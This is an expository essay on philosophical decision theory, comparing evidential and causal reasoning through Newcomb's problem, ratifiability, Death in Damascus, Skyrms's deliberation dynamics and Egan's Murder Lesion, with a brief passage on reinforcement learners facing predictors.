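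In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to keep the evidential formula by restricting what counts as a genuine choice. One proposal, Chance Indifference, requires every option to have the same objective chance. A weaker one, Chance Transparency, requires the agent to be certain what the chances of its options are. Under either requirement, an agent learns nothing from its choice about which hypothesis is true, since all the hypotheses gave that choice the same chance. Choices that come with foreknowledge, like the pregnant woman's, need the stronger requirement. A fair coin tossed after the inclination has been recorded satisfies Chance Indifference exactly. A person with a strong urge would satisfy Chance Indifference only if the urge had stopped affecting the chances by the time of the final choice, which is a demanding condition.

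Stern also thinks that Glymour and Meek's interventions were never quite evidential. Glymour and Meek gave an intervention zero probability beforehand, so conditioning on it means asking what would be likely given a hypothetical act, rather than what is likely given the agent's actual act. Stern says the same of Pearl's "do". Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* argues instead that probabilities after an intervention can count as conditional probabilities of a certain kind. This dispute matters for an agent that never goes against its inclination, because an evidential theory that could condition on options of zero probability in this way would need no repair to handle that agent.

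### Causal, evidential or counterfactual?

The regret decision criterion is easiest to defend as causal decision theory with more evidence. It gives the same values as the causal formula whenever K determines what each option would yield, without any assumption about screening off. The criterion is narrower than causal decision theory because it uses only one piece of evidence, the agent's inclination. A gambler who also smelled drink on his own breath should condition on that too.

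The gambler's reasoning can also be described as evidential. Evidential decision theory tells him to condition on everything he knows, including that he is drawn to machine 1. The casino's win rates describe only people who played the machine they were drawn to, so he need not treat machine 2's rate as his own chance of winning on it. If going against his inclination is independent of drink and lights, he will calculate the same 45% chance of winning as a causal theorist and switch machines.

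This claim fails when the final choice provides evidence beyond what the inclination provides. Stern mentions a predictor who considers both the player's inclination and whether the player will follow through on it. Suppose that, of the players inclined to take one box, 99% do so and find the million 95% of the time, while the 1% who switch find it 5% of the time. The probability of the million given the inclination alone is 0.941.

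| For a player inclined to take one box | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Regret decision criterion | 941,000 | 942,000 |
| Evidential value | 950,000 | 51,000 |

The criterion agrees with the causal theory. An experimenter could confirm its figures only by randomising carefully. MacDermott and colleagues note that whoever assigns the options must be outside the system, so that the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. If the predictor could foresee the coin toss as well as it foresees changes of mind, players assigned to take both boxes would win about 51,000 on average, and the experiment would no longer measure the effect of switching.

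Bareinboim and colleagues presented their rule as counterfactual reasoning. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, gives the background to this view by ranking causal questions on a ladder, with observation on the first rung, intervention on the second and counterfactuals on the third. He puts personalised decision-making on the third rung, which a framework that represents only interventions cannot reach. By this standard, E[Y_a | X=i] belongs on the third rung when a differs from i, because it concerns an option that people who acted on i did not take.

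But if somebody records the inclination before the final choice, the same number is E[Y | do(a), I=i], which is on the second rung. MacDermott and colleagues say that causal decision theorists need a model on this rung, while evidential decision theorists need only one on the first. A gambler who has only old records and an old trial needs a counterfactual assumption, consistency, to combine them, but he doesn't need it if he has an experiment that records intentions. Either way he compares the same averages and makes the same choice. He may need a counterfactual assumption to find the averages, but the theory he applies to them is causal.

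### Does either theory recommend looking?

Joyce's requirement to take in free evidence resembles a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967, according to which free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. For an agent that could examine its inclination first, the theorem states that

Σ_i P(i) · max_a E[Y_a | X=i] ≥ max_a Σ_i P(i) · E[Y_a | X=i]

An agent that learns its inclination and then picks the best option for it can't do worse on average than one that must pick the same option whatever its inclination. By the causal calculation, looking at their inclinations raises the casino customers' chance of winning from 30% to 45%. By the evidential calculation, it raises the chance from 15% to 45%, if the customers think that the choices they would make without looking would reflect their inclinations as other customers' choices do.

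Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem does not hold in general, even for causal agents. In one of his cases, you must take either a black or a white box, and you may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected you to look, the black box holds $1 and the white box nothing. If not, the white box holds $2 and the black box nothing. You are 50% confident that the predictor expected you to look. If you don't look, you will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average by your present beliefs. If you look, you will become confident that the predictor expected it and take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 on average by your present beliefs. A causal agent therefore prefers not to look. The weather is irrelevant, and looking is harmful because the act itself is evidence about the prediction. Examining one's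 inclination would be unwise for the same reason if a predictor had filled the boxes according to whether it expected that examination.

For evidential agents the exceptions are more common. Schwarz derives a condition for the theorem to hold in their case. Apart from requiring that knowledge itself doesn't spoil the options, it requires each possible finding to be equally probable whether the agent looks first or takes any given option without looking:

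P(finding | take a without looking) = P(finding | look first)

Newcomb's problem violates this condition when the agent can learn its own inclination. Suppose, as before, that half of the players are natural one-boxers, and that the predictor is right about 90% of each group and responds only to inclinations. An evidential agent that looks inward will take both boxes whatever it finds, because its choice is then no longer evidence about the million. It expects $901,000 if it finds that it is a natural one-boxer and $101,000 if it finds that it is not, an average of $501,000. If it takes one box without looking, it expects $900,000. It should therefore refuse to look, and would pay up to $399,000 to remain ignorant. The tickle defence says that evidential agents will take both boxes because they know their own inclinations, but an agent that doesn't yet know its inclination would, by evidential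 reasoning, choose not to learn it.

A defender can object that the figure of 900,000 assumes the agent's unexamined choice is tied to its inclination in the way that other players' choices are. If the agent knows that it takes one box because of an evidential calculation, the choice may be no evidence of its inclination. The million is then equally likely whatever the agent does, so it takes both boxes even without looking at its inclination, and it expects 501,000 whether or not it looks.

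In similar cases in the literature, the information is about the box's contents rather than the agent's inclination. Wells considers a player who may look inside the opaque box before choosing, where the predictor is 60% reliable. An evidential agent knows that it will take both boxes if it looks, so it treats looking as evidence that the box is empty. It calculates an expected payoff of 401,000 for looking and 600,000 for taking one box straight away. Isaacs and Levinstein describe a player who will learn the contents unless she pays $1, and the evidential formula recommends paying. They find this less troubling than the case in which John pays to make a red light less informative. The player is protecting herself from a later choice that she now regards as worse, whereas John has no later choice to guard against.

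If Susan examines her craving, she will smoke whatever she finds. If looking is no evidence about the craving, her expected payoff is −34.7 if she has one (probability 0.34) and +2.7 if she doesn't (probability 0.66), which averages −10. Abstaining without looking scores −11.1, so looking is slightly better by the evidential formula. But people may be more likely to wonder whether they crave a cigarette when they do crave one. If looking raised the probability of a craving from 0.34 to more than about 0.37, abstaining without looking would be better by that formula. A causal agent in her position is indifferent about looking, as long as looking doesn't itself change the payoff, because it will smoke either way.

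Wells's main example goes further, since an evidential agent can choose what to look at in order to get the advice it wants. A predictor has forecast which of two boxes, A or B, Sue will take, and coin tosses have decided where to put $100 and how to set a red and a green switch. If the forecast was A, four arrangements are equally likely: the money is in A with both switches on, in A with only green on, in B with only green on, or in B with both off. If the forecast was B, the letters and the colours trade places. Sue may look at one switch before choosing. Wells assumes for simplicity that the predictor is always right, which gives these evidential values:

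| What Sue has seen | Taking A | Taking B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| Red switch on | 100 | 67 |
| Red switch off | 33 | 0 |
| Green switch on | 67 | 100 |
| Green switch off | 0 | 33 |

According to the evidential theory, Sue should take A if she looks at the red switch and B if she looks at the green one, whatever she sees. Looking at either scores 50, the same as choosing at once, so the theory permits her to look at either. Wells thinks that an agent shouldn't be able to manipulate the demands of rationality in this way. If Sue thinks she is equally likely to take either box, the causal formula rates them equally whichever switch she sees. If she is already sure what she will do, the formula favours one box, but which one depends on whether the switch is on, so she can't arrange the result in advance.

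Declining free information does not by itself refute the evidential theory because, as Wells points out, Patrick Maher showed in 1990 that causal agents sometimes decline it too. In *Don't look now*, Ahmed and Salow (2017) argue that Good's theorem may be false and that "look before you leap" is the wrong advice. They say you should instead make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking is rational if and only if it is a way of doing this. By this standard, a gambler has a reason to examine his inclination, since he will play machine 2 if he finds one inclination and machine 1 if he finds the other. A player in Newcomb's problem who will take both boxes whatever she learns about herself has no such reason.

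## Does an option still look best once one has settled on it?

Once an agent has consulted its inclination and made up its mind, it also knows what it has decided. If decisions are symptoms of a hidden state, this knowledge can change how the options compare, and the agent may wish, before acting, that it had decided differently. Richard Jeffrey proposed ratifiability as a test for such cases in the early 1980s. An option is ratifiable if no alternative looks better when the agent supposes it has decided on that option.

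### Deciding and doing

Jeffrey wanted the test to repair the evidential theory without bringing in causes. Write δA for a decision to do A. The agent supposes δA and works out the evidential value of performing each option B:

V(B | δA) = Σ_s P(s | B, δA) · u(s, B)

A is ratifiable if no option has a higher value than A on this supposition.

The formula uses the probability of each state given that the agent decided on A and then did B. If decisions always led to the matching act, this condition would have probability zero for every B other than A, leaving nothing to compare A with. Jeffrey therefore treats the decision as an earlier event than the act and allows for accidents in between. His examples, as Sobel quotes them, include a brain haemorrhage that stops a prisoner from confessing as planned and a secret dose of sodium pentothal that makes him confess against his plan. A change of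 mind does not count as an accident, because the prisoner would then have made a different final decision.

Jeffrey applied the test to the prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners confess, each gets 4 years, and if both stay silent, each gets 1. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets 10 years. Suppose a prisoner thinks that his partner will do whatever he himself decides, with probability 0.95, and that accidents are very rare. By the ordinary evidential formula, confessing scores −3.8 and silence −1.45, so he stays silent. Now suppose also that his own accidents are unrelated to what his partner does:

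| | Confessing | Staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided to confess | −3.8 | −9.55 |
| Having decided to stay silent | −0.2 | −1.45 |

Confessing does better in both rows, so it is the only ratifiable option. Jeffrey thought this was the right answer.

Bas van Fraassen then suggested to Jeffrey that the same accidents might affect both prisoners. If whatever stops one from confessing tends to stop the other, a prisoner who decides to confess but fails to do so can expect his partner to fail too. Silence then scores −1.45 in both rows and confessing −3.8, so silence becomes the only ratifiable option. Jeffrey accepted the objection. He had defended the test in 1981. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), he wrote that it works in many problem cases but, "alas!", not in all.

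Sobel finds van Fraassen's story far-fetched, because it is hard to see why a haemorrhage should strike one prisoner only when it strikes the other. He thinks the popcorn problem is a better objection. A man who decides to fetch popcorn might fail to get there because a truck hits him, which would be no evidence about whether there is any popcorn. If he decides to stay but finds himself walking to the lobby anyway, the hidden signal probably moved him, so there is probably popcorn. Once he has decided to stay, he would therefore rate going above staying. By Jeffrey's test only going is ratifiable, even though the man is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out.

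### The causal version

Causal decision theorists have their own version of the test, which does not depend on accidents. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, calls A causally ratifiable when, for every alternative B,

U(A | δA) ≥ U(B | δA)

where U(B | δA) = Σ_K P(K | δA) · u(K, B)

Deciding to do A changes the agent's probabilities for the dependency hypotheses, and the agent then uses these revised probabilities to evaluate every option. It still has to imagine doing B after deciding on A, but it never has to ask what doing B would be evidence of.

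Van Fraassen's story now makes no difference, because a prisoner who has decided to confess is 95% sure that his partner will confess, and so scores silence at −9.55 whatever might cause him to slip. In the popcorn problem, with the payoffs used earlier, a man who has decided to go scores going at 9.2 and staying at −1.9, while a man who has decided to stay scores them at about −10 and 0. Both options are ratifiable, so the causal version no longer rules out the sensible choice, but it also allows the foolish one.

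Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, points out a connection between the two theories here. If acts always follow decisions, the evidential value of A is its causal value on the supposition of A:

V(A) = U(A | A)

An option is therefore ratifiable when, supposing one has settled on it, its evidential value is at least as high as the *causal* value of each rival. By this standard, the evidential theory values that option correctly but errs by using a different set of probabilities for each rival.

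In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes scores 1,000 more than taking one, whichever option the agent has decided on, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing because it scores each option on the supposition that the agent takes it.

Skyrms also proved that some agents can be sure of choosing a ratifiable option. Suppose an agent knows that she will pick the option with the highest causal expected utility after learning what she is going to learn, and knows how she will break ties. She will then choose A only if what she learns makes A best. Learning that she will choose A amounts to learning that one of the findings that make A best came up, so A is still best even if she doesn't know which one. In Newcomb's problem she must be certain from the start that she will take both boxes, because nothing else is ratifiable. She assigns one-boxing a probability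 of zero, so its evidential expected utility is undefined.

### The effect among those who decide

Ratifiability has the same form as a quantity that statisticians use. Suppose, as before, that the dependency hypotheses fix what each option would yield and that the agent cares only about the yield. Then U(B | δA) is the average result that B would bring people who decide on A, and the test becomes

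E[Y_A | δA] − E[Y_B | δA] ≥ 0 for every B

The left-hand side is the effect of treatment on the treated, with "decided on A" in place of "inclined to A". An option is ratifiable when the people who decide on it would have done no better, on average, with any other option. In Newcomb's problem the effect is −1,000 for people who decide on one box and +1,000 for people who decide on both.

The regret decision criterion selects the best option for people with a given inclination. An option is ratifiable if the same comparison, made for people who have decided on it, selects that option. For people who act without reflecting, the inclination and the decision are the same, so the same figures can be used for both comparisons. Those figures may not hold for people who reflect.

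### Pearl's two schools

Pearl built a paradox on this in 2010. Researchers want to know which of two schools, A or B, teaches better. They assign 200 students at random, 100 to each school, and let another 200 choose, of whom 100 pick A and 100 pick B. At the end of the year everybody sits the same state exam:

| | School A | School B |
|---|---|---|
| Students who chose the school | All fail | All fail |
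| Students whom the researchers assigned to it | Half pass | Half pass |

As in the casino, one can combine the two rows to find how students who were going to choose A would do at B:

E[Y_B | X=A] = (0.5 − 0.5 × 0) / 0.5 = 1

A student who was going to choose either A or B is certain to pass at the other.

Pearl offers a possible explanation. School A neglects mathematics and school B neglects history, while the exam requires both. Students choose the school that suits their strengths, and so avoid the subject they most need to study. A student who is good at history goes to A, learns no mathematics and fails.

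The researchers publish their results, and a student called Joe reads them. He was about to choose A, but the data show that students who choose A would do much better at B, so he decides on B. The data also show that students who choose B would do much better at A, so he now has the same reason to switch back and might as well toss a coin.

Pearl answers that the data describe students who chose by comparing the schools with their own goals and personalities. Joe has also taken the data into account, so he no longer chooses as they did, and the figures for people who chose B need not apply to him. They would apply if he dismissed the study because he thought himself special, and if all the students in it had thought the same about themselves. He would then be bound to fail, but he would not keep changing his mind, because he would not believe the data. Pearl concludes that Joe should switch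 to B when he first finds himself about to choose A, but says we do not know whether he should switch after seeing how futile his choices look.

If Pearl's explanation of the results is right, Joe is good at history, and deciding on B does not change that. In his first step, from A to B, he relies on a fact about himself that led him to prefer A. In his second step, he reasons as if changing his mind had made him a mathematician. If he was inclined to A and has decided on B, he will pass at B and fail at A, so B is ratifiable for him and he can stop there.

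### Death in Damascus

In other problems, there is as much reason to change one's mind a second time as there was the first. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed in their 1978 defence of causal decision theory. In Khan's version, Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death works from an appointment book that names a city and reliably predicts where she will finally be. She values survival at 10 and the journey at −1.

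| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Suppose the book is right 99% of the time whichever city she goes to. The causal values are then:

| | Staying | Fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided to stay | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| Having decided to flee | 9.9 | −0.9 |

Whichever option she decides on, staying or fleeing, she wishes she had decided on the other, so neither is ratifiable. An evidential agent doesn't have this problem. It compares 0.1 for staying with −0.9 for fleeing, concludes that Death will probably find it wherever it goes, and stays to avoid the journey.

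Switching works in the casino because drink and blinking lights are the same after the gambler changes his mind. Once he has moved from machine 1 to machine 2, machine 2 is still the better machine for him. In Damascus the hidden state is an entry in a book that matches the final choice, so each change of mind is also news about where Death will be. In symbols, the casino satisfies

P(K | X, δ) = P(K | X)

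and Damascus satisfies

P(K | X, δ) = P(K | δ)

where X is the inclination and δ the decision. In the casino, the decision adds nothing once one knows the inclination. In Damascus, the inclination adds nothing once one knows the decision.

In an intermediate case, the book is always accurate, but Tereza does not know whether it records her first inclination or her final choice. She is inclined to stay and decides to flee. Let w be her probability that the book records the inclination, so that Death is in Damascus with probability w. Fleeing scores 9w − (1 − w) and staying scores 10(1 − w), so fleeing is at least as good when w is 0.55 or more. Her decision to flee is then ratifiable after a single change of mind. If w is lower, neither city is ratifiable.

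Pearl's figures cannot show which kind of problem Joe faces. They would be the same if an examiner foresaw which school each student would finally choose if free to do so, and failed anyone who attended it. All the free choosers would fail, as would the half of the randomly assigned students who were sent where they would have gone anyway. The other half would pass. But in this case a student who switched after reading the study would fail, because the examiner would have foreseen the switch. No student in the study noticed a leaning and then deliberately went against it, so the researchers would have to follow students like Joe to tell the two explanations apart.

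Joyce cites Pearl's report in a short list of examples that differ little from Death in Damascus, and says that none of them has a causally ratifiable act. That description fits the version with the examiner. It also fits Pearl's version if one treats "choosing B" as the same event for Joe as for the students in the data, but Pearl rejects that step.

### Tossing a coin

Tereza might find a way out by using a random device like Joe's coin. In a *mixed option*, the agent chooses the odds and lets the device determine the act. Harper examined this idea in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory* (1986).

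Suppose that Death knows the odds Tereza has set but cannot foresee the device's result, and picks his city with the same odds. Let p be the probability that he is in Aleppo. Staying is worth 10p and fleeing is worth 9 − 10p, so the two are equal when p is 0.45. If she sets her device to flee with probability 0.45, then, supposing she has decided on this mixture, staying, fleeing and the mixture all score 4.5. Nothing beats the mixture, so it is ratifiable. A fair coin is not ratifiable, because p would then be 0.5, and staying would score 5 while the coin scored 4.5. Khan puts the recommended chance of fleeing at 0.474, which fits a payoff of 0 for meeting Death in Aleppo instead of the table's −1.

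Skyrms warns against assuming that a ratifiable mixture always exists. Randomising might have drawbacks large enough to make an unmixed option better. A hostile predictor might foresee that the agent will randomise, or even how the device will fall. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects to a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David Wallace in which deliberation ends in a mixed decision. He argues that in many of the relevant cases the proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and he tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

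Joyce accepts that some mixture is ratifiable but sees no reason to prefer it. Once Tereza has decided on the mixture, every option scores 4.5, so she has no reason either to abandon it or to carry it out. Choosing the mixture may be a convenient way to end her indecision.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this indifference shows that something is wrong with the causal theory. Suppose Tereza has settled into believing that Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.45, and somebody offers to sell her, for 1, a fair coin whose outcome Death cannot predict. Before its price, letting the coin decide is worth 4.5 wherever Death is, since (0 + 9)/2 and (10 − 1)/2 are both 4.5. But by the causal formula, staying is also worth 4.5, so she declines to pay. An onlooker would expect her to survive half of the time with the coin and one time in a hundred without it. An evidential agent would pay, because she values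 staying at 0.1.

### Must a rational choice be ratifiable?

According to Schwarz, a popular response to unstable problems in the early 1980s was to add a ratifiability requirement to causal decision theory. On one version, an agent should choose an option with the highest expected utility among the ratifiable ones. Joyce says that Harper, Paul Weirich and Sobel have held that only causally ratifiable acts can be rational, so Sobel appears to have rejected Jeffrey's version of the test but accepted the causal one.

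Skyrms proved a theorem that gives one argument for the requirement. If an option stays ratifiable right up to the moment of choice, and the agent's conditional probabilities change smoothly during deliberation, then that option has the highest causal expected utility when the agent chooses it. This expected utility is calculated from the agent's beliefs at that moment, which may be false. For example, a man who has talked himself into expecting popcorn at the counter can satisfy the theorem even though there is none.

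The requirement also gives no guidance when several options pass the test, and causal and evidential theories can still disagree about which of these to choose. In a problem that Skyrms calls the Nice Demon, a perfectly reliable predictor rewards the agent for doing what it predicted, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Whichever act the agent decides on, the other would then yield nothing, so both are ratifiable. If the agent starts out 90% confident that the demon predicted the first act, causal theory values the acts at 0.9 and 0.2 and favours the first. Evidential theory compares what each act would be worth once chosen, which gives values of 1 and 2, and favours the second.

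An example that Joyce credits to Anil Gupta shows a worse problem, in which the only ratifiable option is a terrible one. An agent can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or not smoke. The following payoffs fit the description:

| | Cigar | Cigarette | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inclined to cigars | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| People inclined to cigarettes | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| People inclined not to smoke | 90 | 90 | 100 |

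Suppose deciding on an option is as good a sign of one's type as being inclined to it. Then cigarettes look better once one has settled on cigars, cigars look better once one has settled on cigarettes, and only not smoking passes the test. An agent with a strong urge to smoke who can't tell which kind of smoker they are would give up about 95 by following the test. If the agent knew their inclination and the payoffs depended only on that, the regret decision criterion would recommend the other kind of tobacco, which has a payoff of 100.

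Wlodek Rabinowicz at first held that stability should carry some weight in a decision without settling it. In *Ratifiability and stability*, Rabinowicz (1988) dropped this view and argued that stability gives an agent no reason for or against an option. Skyrms makes a similar concession for problems in which nothing is ratifiable. A deliberator who foresees that no option will be ratifiable may as well ignore the ratifiability test and take the option with the highest current expected utility, regardless of later regret.

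Joyce distinguishes two "no regrets" principles in trying to explain what is right in the idea that you shouldn't do what you can foresee regretting. According to No Regrets-I, you may not choose A if you know that you will later have better evidence about its consequences and will then think some alternative better. According to No Regrets-II, you may not choose A if this knowledge makes A's expected utility lower than an alternative's *now*. Suppose an expert on hot peppers tells you that you will bitterly regret eating the one in your hand. This is news about the pepper, so it lowers the expected utility you now assign to eating it, and both principles forbid eating it.

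In Death in Damascus the two principles separate. Tereza's present estimate of any option is an average over the decisions she might make:

U(stay) = P(δstay) · U(stay | δstay) + P(δflee) · U(stay | δflee)

Suppose she thinks it 55.1% likely that she will decide to stay. Staying then scores 0.551 × 0.1 + 0.449 × 9.9 = 4.5, and fleeing scores 0.551 × 8.9 + 0.449 × (−0.9) = 4.5. If she decides to stay, she will regret it, because fleeing will then score 8.8 more than staying. These scores already include that regret, weighted by its probability, so Joyce argues that treating it as a separate objection to staying would count it twice. No Regrets-I forbids choosing either city, while No Regrets-II permits choosing either.

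He adds that regret may be unwarranted. With the beliefs just described, Tereza is 55% sure that Death is in Damascus, so she thinks there is a 45% chance that she ought not to regret staying. If her decision is irrevocable, she has nothing better to go on than these beliefs. If she can revoke it, she will waver until she holds them again.

This reply is less comforting than it sounds, because Tereza is also 99% sure that Death will be in whichever city she picks, and so that her regret will be warranted. Joyce can answer that this belief does not favour one city over the other. But it does favour using the unpredictable coin over making up her own mind, and his rule gives it no weight there either. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one accepts the causal theory's premise that Death's entry in the book should count as fixed because it is already written.

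### Learners and ratifiable policies

Ratifiability also limits what some learning programs can learn to do. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour, or *policy*, to get more reward. A value-based learner estimates the reward from each action and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that when rewards can depend directly on the learner's policy, as in Newcomb's problem, value-based learners can converge only to ratifiable policies and may fail to converge to the best policy.

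Suppose, for example, that a predictor knows a learner's usual choice but can't foresee when the learner will explore. While the learner usually takes one box, it earns 1,000,000 by doing so and 1,001,000 when it occasionally explores by taking both. Its estimate for two-boxing rises above that for one-boxing, so two-boxing becomes its usual choice. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, so two-boxing earns 1,000 and exploratory one-boxing earns nothing. The learner keeps taking both boxes and earning 1,000, though a fixed habit of one-boxing would have earned 1,000,000.

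The exploratory actions serve the same purpose as the coin in an experiment that randomises among people with the same inclination. They show how good the other option is while the usual choice, and the predictor's response to it, stay the same. The learner therefore compares U(A | δA) with U(B | δA), and moves to B whenever the second is higher. In Death in Damascus, a learner that usually stays does better when it occasionally flees, and one that usually flees does better when it occasionally stays, so the learner can't settle on either city.

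If the predictor could also foresee the exploratory actions, one-boxing would always earn 1,000,000 and two-boxing 1,000, so the same learner would settle on one-boxing instead.

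## What happens if every new leaning counts as fresh evidence?

A learner in Damascus never settles, because each new habit changes which city is safer. A person can also fail to settle just by thinking. She works out which option is better, notices that she now leans towards it, treats the leaning as evidence about the hidden state, and finds that the other option is now better. Under the regret decision criterion she would stop after her first leaning, but Brian Skyrms modelled an agent who keeps updating on each new one.

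### Deliberation as a loop

Skyrms (1990) presented the model in his book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. An undecided agent has a probability for each option, which is how likely she thinks she is to take it. Skyrms calls this set of probabilities her *state of indecision*. Each round of deliberation has four steps.

1. She calculates the causal expected utility of each option, using her present probabilities for the hidden states.
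2. She averages these utilities, weighting each by how likely she is to take the option. The result is the *status quo*, which is what she can expect if she stops thinking now.
3. She raises her probability of taking options that are better than the status quo, and lowers the others to make room.
4. She revises her probabilities for the hidden states, since what she is likely to do is evidence about them.

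Then she starts again with the new figures. A state that another round would leave unchanged is a *deliberational equilibrium*.

She moves by degrees because she expects to learn more. According to Pacuit's lecture slides on the book, titled *Models of Strategic Reasoning* (2012), Skyrms thinks it would be incoherent for her to jump straight to the best-looking option while she believes that further rounds might change her mind. This assumes that she loses nothing by thinking longer.

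The third step needs a definite rule, and Skyrms took one from John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium. Write p_i for the agent's probability of taking option A_i, and SQ for the value of the status quo. The appeal of an option is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or zero if it doesn't:

c_i = max(U(A_i) − SQ, 0)

The new probability of taking the option is

p_i′ = (k · p_i + c_i) / (k + Σ_j c_j)

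where k is an "index of caution". The larger k is, the less her probabilities move in one round. For the fourth step, the simplest method is to keep fixed what each option would indicate about the states, and to recalculate

P′(K) = Σ_i P(K | A_i) · p_i′

Other rules would also work for the third step. In *Dynamic Deliberation*, Harper (1993) describes one that Skyrms borrowed from evolutionary biology. It multiplies each p_i by U(A_i)/SQ. Skyrms requires only that a rule "seek the good", meaning that it may raise an option's probability only if the option beats the status quo, and must raise the combined probability of all the options that do. Every such rule has the same equilibria, which are the states in which no option beats the status quo.

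### Mary and the lesion

Andy Egan's best-known test for the causal theory, Murder Lesion, suits this model well. Mary is wondering whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. A hit would be very good for her and a miss very bad, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts. She has trained for this and expects that she would hit. But she knows of a brain lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and a shaking hand at the critical moment, and most people who shoot have it. (The puzzle leaves morality aside.)

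James Joyce gave the story numbers. One person in five has the lesion. Carriers shoot with probability 0.8 and other people with probability 0.1. Shooting is worth −30 to someone with the lesion and 10 to someone without it, and refraining is worth 0. Of 100 people, then, 24 shoot, including 16 carriers, and 76 refrain, including 4 carriers:

P(lesion | shoot) = 16/24 = 0.667

P(lesion | refrain) = 4/76 = 0.053

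On her initial beliefs, the causal formula gives

U(shoot) = 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2

and so favours shooting. In general, if ℓ is her probability of having the lesion, shooting scores 10 − 40ℓ, which is positive as long as ℓ is below 0.25.

Suppose Mary deliberates by Nash's rule with k = 10 and starts out thinking she is as likely to shoot as anybody else.

| | P(shoot) | P(lesion) | Value of shooting |
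|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.240 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
| After 1 round | 0.340 | 0.262 | −0.46 |
| After 2 rounds | 0.335 | 0.258 | −0.33 |
| After 3 rounds | 0.331 | 0.256 | −0.24 |
| In the limit | 0.321 | 0.250 | 0 |

Shooting looks good to Mary at first, so she becomes more likely to do it. This raises her probability that she has the lesion, which makes shooting less attractive. The first round takes her slightly past the equilibrium, and she then moves back in smaller and smaller steps. At the equilibrium she gives the lesion a probability of 0.25, and both options score 0. Joyce concludes that Mary may then do either.

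Mary may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. With k = 1, her probability of shooting jumps from 0.24 to 0.70 and then drops to 0.09. After a few more rounds it swings between about 0.07 and 0.86 and never settles. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that in problems like this a deliberator who adjusts continuously is sure to converge, and so is one who adjusts in steps that shrink suitably over time.

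In Joyce's own version of the loop, as Khan restates it, Mary learns the expected utilities themselves and conditions on them as she would on any other evidence. Her new probability for the lesion is her old probability given that shooting had an expected utility of 2. That value is a sign that she will shoot, and therefore a sign of the lesion. She stops updating when learning the expected utilities no longer changes her probability of shooting.

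### Egan's objection

Egan judged that shooting is irrational and that the causal theory is mistaken because it endorses shooting. He held as a general principle that you shouldn't choose an option you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. If Mary shoots, she probably has the lesion and will probably miss. He reported that the people he asked agreed with him about the case.

Armendt replies that Egan has attributed the wrong theory to his opponents. Egan described it as ranking options by their expected results while holding fixed the agent's initial views about what would cause what, but Armendt says it uses her current views. On Mary's initial beliefs, shooting ranks higher. Once she notices that she is about to shoot, she believes she probably has the lesion, and from then on the causal formula ranks refraining higher, as Egan thinks it should. In Joyce's figures, shooting scores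 −16.7 for a woman who is sure she will shoot.

Armendt also questions why anyone should stop there. If Mary now becomes sure that she will refrain, the probability of the lesion falls to 0.053 and shooting scores 7.9, so neither option is ratifiable. Armendt argues that Egan's intuition comes from taking one step of the deliberation and then stopping for no particular reason.

I find the first of these replies stronger than the second.

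Egan did misdescribe the theory, but people who settle on refraining may have a reason. On average, women who refrain miss a gain of 7.9, while women who shoot lose 16.7. Joyce suspects that loss aversion and the framing of the story explain the intuition against shooting. Armendt is doubtful, because Egan stresses what Mary expects to happen more than how much she dreads it.

Other philosophers also denied that Egan had found a counterexample. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that the causal theory's verdict and Egan's reason for rejecting it rest on inconsistent descriptions of Mary's situation. He adds that the case still exposes a problem, because the theory can recommend acts that look worse once the agent has decided on them. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute the causal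 theory, Egan's cases don't either. Ahmed defends the rival evidential theory, so he had reason to welcome a new objection to the causal one.

### Must deliberation reach equilibrium?

Frank Arntzenius thought cases like Egan's do reveal a fault in the causal theory, though he had no strong intuition about what the agent should do. His example in *No Regrets* (2007) is Johnny, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he isn't one and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks it only 1% likely that he is a psychopath, but 90% likely given that he presses. On his initial beliefs, pressing scores 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Once he is sure that he will press, it scores −89.

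Arntzenius is troubled that Johnny can foresee his regret, and proposes that someone who decides rationally should never know in advance that they will wish they had decided otherwise. He names this maxim after Edith Piaf, for her song about regretting nothing. Johnny violates it whichever way he decides.

Arntzenius therefore adds to the causal theory the requirement that a rational agent's probabilities for her own acts be in equilibrium at the end of deliberation. For Johnny, this means a probability of 1/11 that he is a psychopath and 10/99, or about 0.1, that he will press. (The figures Arntzenius prints are slightly off, and would give pressing a score of 1.) He treats the step-by-step process as an aid to seeing that such a state exists. An ideally rational person would be in equilibrium all along, because she would never have the wrong probabilities. If there are several equilibria,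 she is in one that no other beats.

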